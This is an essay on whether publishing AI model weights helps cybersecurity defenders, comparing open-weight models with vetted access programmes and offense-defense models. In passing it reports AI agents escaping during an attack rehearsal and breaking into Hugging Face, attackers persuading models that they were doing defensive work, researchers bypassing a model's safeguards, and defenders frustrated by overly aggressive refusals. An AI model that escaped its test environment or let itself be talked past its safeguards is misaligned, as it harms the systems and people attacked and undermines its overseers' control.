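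Refusals do get in defenders' way. The same letter says Fable's protections against offensive use were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day. CNA reports that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, so a customer who pays for the stronger model gets a weaker one for this work. More permissive access would solve that without publishing any weights. A company that won't show its source code to an outside provider has a better reason to want its own copy of a model. Such a company could run Antares, a group of open-weight models from Cisco that search code for vulnerabilities.

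### Rehearsing an attack

In a rehearsal, a company lets a model attack its network to see which defences hold and whether anyone notices. How much the company learns depends on how strong the model is. Irregular also gave GLM-5.2 a set of simulated attacks that required many steps. The model often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in, but it finished none of the attacks. A company that rehearsed with GLM-5.2 would learn whether its alarms go off at the start of an attack. But it could easily conclude that its inner systems are safe when a stronger model would have reached them. Testers can partly correct for this by starting the model partway through the attack with a stolen password.

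Refusals are the biggest obstacle here, because the defender is asking the model for a real attack on real machines. CNA reports that attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. Providers therefore hesitate to take a customer's word that a request is defensive.

The agents may also escape, as OpenAI's did. Other companies that rehearse attacks with unrestricted agents run a similar risk. A defender with its own copy of the weights can disconnect the whole test network from the internet, while a hosted model needs at least one open connection to its provider. Having the weights is therefore useful for the most dangerous rehearsals, but most of the models that would make those rehearsals realistic are closed.

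### Building and testing detectors

A detector reads a stream of events and flags the suspicious ones. It can be a list of rules, a small model or, as at Hugging Face, a large model that sorts the warnings other programs produce. In daily use, a detector's low cost and consistency matter more than how capable it is. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the software company Town, told Newcomer that continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive but is now worth the money.

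Consistency matters because almost all events are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a company records a million events a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the staff get 1,000 false alarms a day. They will adjust the detector until they can handle the number of alarms. If the provider then replaces the underlying model and the error rate doubles, the false alarms double too, and the staff may start to ignore them. Keeping a fixed copy of the weights prevents the provider from changing the error rate in this way.

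To test a detector, as in a rehearsal, its builders need realistic attacks. This requires a model that will carry out attacks and is about as good at them as the expected attackers. If those attackers use a particular open-weight model, the builders can download the same one and record how it typically behaves. They could not do this with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because only OpenAI had the weights of the models behind them.

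### Studying the model itself

The letter's signatories also argue that open weights let a broad community examine models, identify their weaknesses and develop safeguards. Much of this work can be done just by using a model, without access to its weights. Far.ai found its jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro although both are closed. Outsiders who want to examine a closed model more closely need its developer's consent. According to OpenAI (2026), it chose METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess how its models had behaved, but it did so after the July attack had already caused harm.

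Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings and what fine-tuning can do to it. The experiments on filtered training data depended on researchers being able to attack their own models by fine-tuning them. Testing how easily people can strip the refusals from a published model also requires the weights. Mazin Gilbert, of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that everyone can see the flaws in open models and that people can therefore fix them. This overstates how visible flaws are in a file of numbers, but researchers can run more experiments on a model they hold.

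This research doesn't always require the strongest model, since researchers can often study how refusals work in general on a smaller or older one. But they can't answer a question about one particular model by studying a different one. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used GLM-5.2's weights to find out why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did.

### Independence from the provider

A defender may want its own copy of a model even if a provider offers a better one with no refusals. The copy keeps sensitive data in-house, stays the same until its owner changes it, and keeps working if the provider withdraws the service.

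The first advantage matters to any organisation whose evidence is sensitive. An attack log can contain working passwords or, at a hospital, patient records. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Swissinfo that with a local model the data "just stays totally in-house". Nino Antulov-Fantulin, who lectures on machine learning for finance at ETH Zurich, said financial institutions are afraid to send sensitive information to distant servers and want to control where a model runs. A company that rents servers to run an open-weight model gets less of this advantage, because its data still goes to the owner of the servers.

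Permissive access to a hosted model doesn't help defenders whose systems can't connect to it. Ondrejka points out that classified and disconnected military systems can't call a commercial service and need models on their own hardware. The same is true of a factory or power station that keeps its control systems off the internet for safety.

Defenders who run their own copy of a model also control when it changes. According to the research institute Brookings, providers of closed models keep full control over how customers use them and have an incentive to update them continuously. Updates are usually improvements, but a stricter safeguard can break a procedure that a security team has already tested. A provider can promise to keep an old version running, but the customer then depends on that promise. A fixed copy, however, falls months or years behind unless its owner replaces it.

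Defenders can lose access to a hosted model, as happened in June 2026 when an order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Eleven days after the order, the administration was still debating how to let the company release them, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By comparison, Hugging Face's investigation took hours. A security team that had built its emergency plan around Fable 5 and suffered a breach that week would have had to find another model while responding. It could have kept using a model stored on its own disk, which no provider or government can switch off.

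A government can still forbid the use of an open-weight model, and a bank would obey. Anyone who owns a copy also depends on someone else to publish the next model, and for now the strongest open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies. Ondrejka wants American laboratories to catch up because he regards American open models as a defence asset.

Running the model also takes hardware. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without large servers could use a 27-billion-parameter model for such an analysis. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four Sparks, small desktop computers from Nvidia. Neither cited a test on a real attack. For a small clinic with no security staff, a hosted service that someone else maintains is probably more realistic.

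### Private copies and public weights

Defenders could get local copies without the weights being published. A developer could license a copy to a power company or a ministry, which could run it offline and keep its data to itself. This would meet most of the demand for independence, but any licensee could leak the file, as happened with LLaMA within a week, and the developer would probably serve large customers first. Publishing the weights would give access to attack victims nobody thought to approve and to researchers whose work the developer would rather not support.

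The defensive jobs that need a model as capable as the attacker's are searching for new flaws and rehearsing strong attacks. Permissive access to a closed model is enough for most such searches and many such rehearsals, as well as for investigations whose evidence may be shared outside the organization. The case for open weights is strongest in confidential investigations, everyday detection and independent research, but most of that work can be done with a model some months behind the best.

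Defenders' needs are a good reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available, but a much weaker reason to publish the first model with a dangerous new ability. The main exception is sites with no internet connection, which might need the strongest model and can't use it as a hosted service. Because these sites are relatively few and easy to identify, licensing copies to them is more practical than licensing copies to the public.

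Better safeguards could make open models less useful for defence. Hugging Face and 36 other companies founded an alliance that wants "to pair openness with strong safeguards", according to Cybersecurity Dive. If researchers made refusals survive fine-tuning, an open-weight model might block an attack log just as the commercial models did, and its owner could not turn the refusals off. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it refused so little, which also makes it useful to attackers.

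## Vetted access to closed models as an alternative

The argument for open weights based on defenders' access depends on the premise that only open weights can give enough defenders access to strong models. Anthropic and OpenAI offer an alternative by keeping their best hacking models on their own servers and relaxing the safeguards for people they have vetted. Both companies have expanded these programmes considerably since April 2026.

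### How a defender gets access

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people who protect computer systems, and Trusted Access for Cyber is the set of rules for admitting them. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security skills, its planned work and the accounts it will use. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's help page for applicants, states that "Approval is not automatic". Members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test.

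Individuals have to show a government identity document, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware key, a small device that confirms who is logging in and is much harder to steal than a password. Anyone without one goes back to ordinary access. If someone breaks the rules using an organisation's access and a third party claims damages, the organisation has to cover the cost, and OpenAI's contract removes the usual limits on the organisation's liability.

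In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filter that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised security tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the filter made almost no difference because the model was still trained to refuse. OpenAI chose unusually sensitive requests for this test, so the results don't show how often Blue would refuse tasks like reading an attack log, which OpenAI recommends it for. But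 a company that wants to rehearse a realistic attack on its own network will probably need Red.

OpenAI monitors approved accounts, and approval doesn't include "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI would not store what the customer sends. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse. An approved employee could turn to crime, or a thief could take over an account, but OpenAI could then close the account.

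### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. In June it added about 150 more, including companies in power, water and healthcare, after requiring each to meet its security standards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thus chose partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them would do. Its separate Cyber Verification Program removes some safeguards from its publicly available models for other security professionals.

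Within a month, the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the newer model may not explain the whole increase. Still, Mozilla benefited from one of the strongest models without holding its weights.

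OpenAI's programme is open to more people. According to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks*, the company said in April that it planned to expand Trusted Access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Those numbers included people whose access level was too low for the specialised model.

### How many of the flaws were fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 counts flaws found, and the company gave no total for how many its partners had fixed. It publishes running totals for a related effort, in which it uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and reports them to each project's maintainers. The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

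| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Over these five months, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number patched rose by 532. By November, the models had also produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked only a sixth. The total of 629 patched flaws overstates how many no longer matter, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. However, Anthropic may miss some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

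Anthropic blames a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they were already getting a flood of low-quality bug reports written by AI. Some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

Companies repair their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that searches a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. So a defender who controls the code and has staff to repair it can fix many flaws even with a weaker model. For an overworked volunteer, a better model adds to the list of flaws still to be fixed.

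Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also calls something about the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic keeps details confidential for the usual 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch, which protects users but makes the totals hard to check.

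Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, tried to check them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found only 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger when its dashboard showed 421. The confidentiality period may explain some of the difference. He also found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Of five vulnerabilities reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one turned out to be real.

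Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The percentage shows that the model seldom invents a bug, but it is a weaker measure of how many of its reports deserve a maintainer's time.

OpenAI has published fewer figures on repairs. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws that an attacker could combine, both in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google fixed a high-severity flaw after OpenAI's report. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. OpenAI said in August that it was still working with others to disclose and repair these.

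These results weaken the premise that defenders need open weights, because vetted defenders have found more flaws than software maintainers can repair. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview would let many more companies search their own code, and those with programmers available to fix the flaws would benefit. But it would also let thousands of strangers send reports to the same volunteer maintainers.

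### How long the advantage lasts

Vetted access gives defenders an advantage only while attackers can't download an equally good model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this period "preparation time" and published its first estimate of the length in July 2026. AISI ran the same tests on the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as it had on earlier closed models, and measured the capability lag as the time between the releases of models with similar results.

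One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. They ranged from tasks that needed only a general technical background to eight that needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

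The other tests were attacks on simulated networks, which a model had to complete by itself. Each model made ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025, but DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on this network.

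The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore run DeepSeek, the weaker model, dozens of times for the price of one Opus attempt. Repeated attempts help with tasks DeepSeek sometimes solves, but not with tasks beyond its ability.

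AISI lists several limitations. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It used only a few simulated networks, and none had staff trying to stop the attack. When a model got stuck, the testers couldn't always tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. Most importantly, the open models had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match those advances as quickly.

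In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In October, however, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*. It based this estimate on its Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of its index combining results from many tests. By then the best open model was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

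The two estimates don't necessarily mean that open models fell further behind between July and October. AISI used its own tests while Epoch used an index, and they compared different models. The April advances probably also contributed to the difference. A model released in August that falls just short of the closed models from April counts as more than four months behind. The lag can therefore grow after a sudden advance in closed models even if open models keep improving at the same rate, and it can shrink quickly once an open model catches up.

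The choice of test can even change whether an open or a closed model comes out ahead. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it ahead of Anthropic's closed Fable 5. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, the best closed model was well ahead. It is also unclear whether open models trail further in hacking than in general. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in hacking than overall, but Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January at four months, which is shorter than its figure for hacking.

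About half a year is a reasonable estimate, with a wide margin either way. In June, Anthropic similarly predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Half a year is enough time for Mozilla to repair a browser that updates itself, but too little to fix most of the open-source flaws in the table. For the time to be useful, vetted access has to reach more people who can write and install patches.

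### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members are at best one in a thousand of them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites, through TechCrunch, a Financial Times report that named 14 of the countries involved. All 14 are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic says it wants to include many more countries, but until it includes Kenya, a hospital in Nairobi can't use Mythos to defend itself.

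Supporters of vetting can answer that far more people benefit from the programme than belong to it. Everyone who uses Firefox gains when Mozilla repairs it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, which encrypts connections on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, and a clinic outside Glasswing is safer once its devices have the update. But nobody in the programme will check whether the clinic's own servers are badly configured.

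The clinic could get help with its server from a security company. In June OpenAI forbade approved customers to use their access on behalf of others. By August it allowed companies such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco to build its models into products and services for their own clients, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This could reach many more small organisations than if each applied for access itself, provided they can afford the service. A small security company may find it harder to get the same access, since it would have to accept unlimited liability.

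Evidence on how long approval takes is mostly anecdotal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that they had passed the identity check but been turned down without an explanation. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person for its own programme immediately. A single complaint doesn't show that OpenAI is generally slow, but a similar rejection during a breach could leave a defender without access when they need it. Organisations can reduce this risk by applying in advance.

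Defenders whom both companies turn down can still download an open-weight model that is about half a year behind, but only because some developers publish capable models. Vetted access therefore partly depends on open weights to serve the people it excludes, though this doesn't require developers to publish the newest and most dangerous model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Defenders can also lose access to a closed model suddenly, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026. The order required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone.

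The order followed a warning about Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed them and gained access to the model's ability to find flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the order, but only for Mythos 5, the more tightly restricted of the two models. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

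The department's authority to do this was doubtful. As the law firm Mayer Brown points out, officials had long held that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to give them power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but a security team that has lost its tools can't wait for a court to rule.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised the protest letter from security leaders. It had a few dozen signatures at first and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos said. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and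 called it a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that people have to assume their adversaries already have leading models or slightly older ones.

The signatories made these judgements within days, before anyone could measure the effect. Some of them work for companies that sell security products. Defenders also lost less than the letter suggests, since Fable 5's safeguards already blocked much of their work. But the signatories were right that attackers who used other models lost nothing.

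The suspension strengthens the case for keeping one's own copy of a model. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that it also raised doubts abroad about relying on American models. However, the signatories asked the government to restore a closed model and to judge risks scientifically and openly. They didn't ask Anthropic to publish the weights. Vetting also helped some defenders, since American organisations that protect critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5.

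A government could make such suspensions less harmful by giving notice, limiting an order to the customers it is worried about, and exempting approved defenders from the start. Providers could prepare by checking where their customers are and who they employ. None of these steps would give a foreign defender a guarantee against a future American order.

### Jaya Baloo's case against gating

Jaya Baloo objects to restricting ("gating") capable models, even when governments do it carefully. She is the chief operating and security officer of Aisle, which uses AI to find and fix flaws. Aisle claimed in June that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. She therefore has a business interest in the question, though restrictions on other companies' models could either hurt Aisle or bring it customers.

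In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, the interviewee was asked for the best case for gating. She says that a capable model packs years of expertise into something anyone can use. Elite government hackers already have that expertise, so the worry is that many more people will be able to carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder, slow the spread of these capabilities and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon. She compares the restrictions to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may gain time.

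She objects that security work can't be divided into attack and defence. The ability that helps someone write an exploit also helps a defender judge how serious a flaw is, repair it and investigate a breach. She thinks officials wrongly assume that the two sides start out roughly equal, when defenders are always short of time, staff and tools. Small companies, unlike large ones, can't make up for a missing model by hiring people. She thinks the American restrictions on exporting encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders, and she fears the same will happen again.

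She would have officials ask whether, overall, a tool helps defenders more than it helps attackers. She bases this on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US agencies decide whether to reveal a flaw they have discovered or keep it for their own use.

Much of this counts against keeping models from defenders altogether, which vetting is meant to avoid. Supporters of vetting can accept that attack and defence need the same skills, and conclude that providers should therefore check the person using the model. Baloo's point about small organisations is harder to answer, because vetting takes effort and large companies are better at handling the paperwork. Access through security companies partly addresses this, and faster approval for small teams would also help.

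Her historical comparisons are less convincing. Encryption mostly protects whoever uses it, while a model that writes exploits directly helps people break into others' systems. When an agency reveals a flaw, it tells the people who can repair it, and their patch makes the knowledge less dangerous. Giving software makers a new model before everyone else is more like this than publishing its weights is.

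Baloo also expects defenders to gain more from AI in the long run, but thinks that attackers have the momentum now. If she is right about both, there is reason to delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities. But the delay would have to slow attackers more than defenders, and she doubts that it would. Whether vetting can do this depends on how many good applicants a provider turns away and how many bad ones it lets in, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given those figures in describing its programme.

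A columnist in Lawfare goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The columnist argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. That may well happen, but vetting is still useful if it only delays it, because software makers can use those months to repair the flaws that such a model would find.

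Baloo's own advice to security chiefs is compatible with vetting. She tells them to assume that their adversaries have capable models, to detect and repair problems faster, and not to depend on a handful of AI providers. A company could follow this advice by applying for vetted access to a closed model to search its code, and keeping an open-weight model on its own machines in case that access fails.

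## Whether equal capability favours attackers or defenders

Approved defenders lose their head start once attackers can download a comparable model. After that, the security argument in the July letter depends on which side gains more when both have the same tools. It could be defenders, because they can fix every flaw they find, or attackers, because they need only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Security researchers faced much the same question long before language models could find flaws, when they argued about whether to publish source code and the flaws in it.

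### The dispute over publishing flaws

Supporters of open-source software argue that it is more secure because many people can look for flaws in the code and fix them. Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

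He starts from the premise that testers find the most obvious flaws early and take longer and longer to find the rest. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding a security flaw in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the chance.

Suppose everyone needs five times as long to find a flaw without the source code. Keeping the code secret then slows attackers, but if the testers also worked without it, their 10,000 hours achieved only as much as 2,000 hours with the code would have. The program is left with more flaws, which exactly offsets the attackers' slower search, so an attacker's chance of success is K/10,000 per hour whether the code is open or secret.

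The same reasoning applies to an AI model that makes everyone five times faster, but only after defenders have had time to use it. When the model first becomes available, people have tested existing software without it, so attackers who have the model start with five times their previous chance of success. If the earlier testing took 10,000 hours, defenders need another 8,000 hours with the model to bring the attackers' chance back to K/10,000. Defenders can run many copies of the model at once, so this needn't take long, but somebody has to test every program and fix the flaws they find.

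In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson pointed out that his result assumes developers fix flaws as soon as anyone finds them, which he did not think happened in practice. He cites a study of IBM, which fixed flaws in its mainframe software only the eighth time people reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months' notice of a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. When he wrote, most network attacks used published flaws that already had patches.

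Anderson also shows that a large number of rare flaws favours attackers. Suppose a program has a million flaws, and each would take a billion hours to find. An attacker who can use any of them needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, so there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

Secrecy is more useful in some fields than in others. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, but a wartime slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) starts from these two slogans and asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

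| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps attackers little** | Information already in the public domain | Open-source software |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information that defenders share among themselves |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden minefield may stop the first soldiers who reach it, but a hacker can easily try the same firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders need the information and nobody can share it with only the friendly ones or order them to improve their defences.

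A model that is good at hacking helps both attackers and defenders a lot, so it belongs with the information that defenders share among themselves. Vetted access is an attempt to share it this way. But nobody has a list of everyone who runs vulnerable software, and by Swire's reasoning that is an argument for wider release.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Anderson's result concerns tools that make both sides equally fast. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attackers or defenders benefit when both sides put more effort into finding flaws.

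Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and defenders fix the ones they find. Attackers can then expect A × (N − D)/N flaws they can still exploit, called zero-days because attackers know about them and the software's developer does not. For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero-days attackers can expect |
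| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simplified ground invasion. An army too small to guard its whole border leaves gaps where an invader can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army leaves none.

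A better AI model could therefore help either side, depending on how many flaws remain after everyone has used it. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss an objection by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers have probably not found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders gain little by looking for them. Their formula supports this when both sides search little. If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, they are likely to have only one in common. The best evidence available in 2019 also supported Rescorla, though not conclusively.

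Nobody knows how far along this curve software is now. The 271 flaws Mozilla repaired in one version of Firefox would be most of the total if the browser had 400, but only a small share if it had 10,000. In their 2019 paper, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defenders only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They are less cautious in an article for War on the Rocks, where they write that the defender will eventually discover every flaw and leave the attacker nothing to exploit. That can happen only if programmers stop adding flaws.

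Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest that attackers and defenders may find the same flaws more often when they use automated tools than when people do the searching. This helps defenders in their formula, which treats any flaw found by both sides as fixed. In practice, a fix takes time to reach users, and attackers who have found the flaw can exploit it in the meantime.

### Software flaws and AI models

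*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how people in AI had already borrowed arguments from this dispute by 2019. OpenAI delayed publishing the weights of its largest GPT-2 models because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his own team's model by comparing it to security research, where people need access to tools to guard against malicious uses. The July letter makes nearly the same argument about hacking.

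Shevlane and Dafoe think such comparisons can mislead. In their framework, the effect of a publication depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically.

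Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Criminals have also tricked a company by imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Much misuse of AI exploits such social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does.

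Hacking models don't fit neatly into this framework. Defenders should cope with them better than with imitated voices, because people can patch software. But each patch fixes only one flaw, and someone who has a hacking model's weights can keep using it to look for others.

Shevlane and Dafoe also expect publication to matter most to people skilled enough to use the knowledge but unable to produce it themselves. Published weights add many people to this group, because running a model takes much less money and expertise than training one. Whether defenders can keep up with them depends largely on how fast fixes arrive.

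### A race for one flaw

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the speed of fixes matters so much. Suppose a program has a flaw that nobody knows about. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per month and defenders at a rate of *d*, independently of each other. A side with a rate of 0.1 takes ten months on average to find the flaw, while a side with a rate of 1 takes one month. Users are protected *L* months after defenders find the flaw, where *L* is the time needed to write, test and install the fix.

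Attackers fail only if defenders find the flaw first and the attackers then don't find it for another L months. The chance that defenders are first is d/(a + d), and the chance that attackers find nothing during the delay is e^(−aL). The chance that attackers get there before the protection does is therefore:

1 − e^(−aL) × d/(a + d)

If attackers and defenders each find a flaw at a rate of 0.1 per month, and protection takes a month after defenders find it, attackers have about a 55% chance of finding it before protection is in place. If a new model makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, that chance rises to about 82%, because protection still takes a month. If the delay also falls to a tenth, about three days, the chance returns to 55%. Even if defenders found the flaw instantly, the faster attackers would have a 63% chance of finding it during a month's delay.

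The equal speed-up helps defenders in one way. The average time that attackers can exploit the flaw before protection arrives falls from 5.5 months to 1.2 months, counting cases where they never find it in time as zero. This helps more against a spy who wants to read a company's email for as long as possible than against a criminal who needs one night to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom.

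Now suppose defenders get the model H months before attackers do, and that attackers can't find the flaw without it. If H is at least as long as L, users are safe from any flaw that defenders find in the first H − L months, because the protection arrives before attackers can start. For flaws that defenders find later, the two sides compete on ordinary terms. The attackers' chance is then:

e^(−d(H − L)) × a/(a + d)

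If both rates are 1, the delay is one month and defenders have a five-month head start, attackers have only about a 1% chance. A five-month head start is within the range AISI found, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by four to seven months.

| Delay before protection | Defenders' head start | Attackers' chance if both rates are 0.1 | Attackers' chance if both rates are 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
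| 3 days | None | 50% | 55% |
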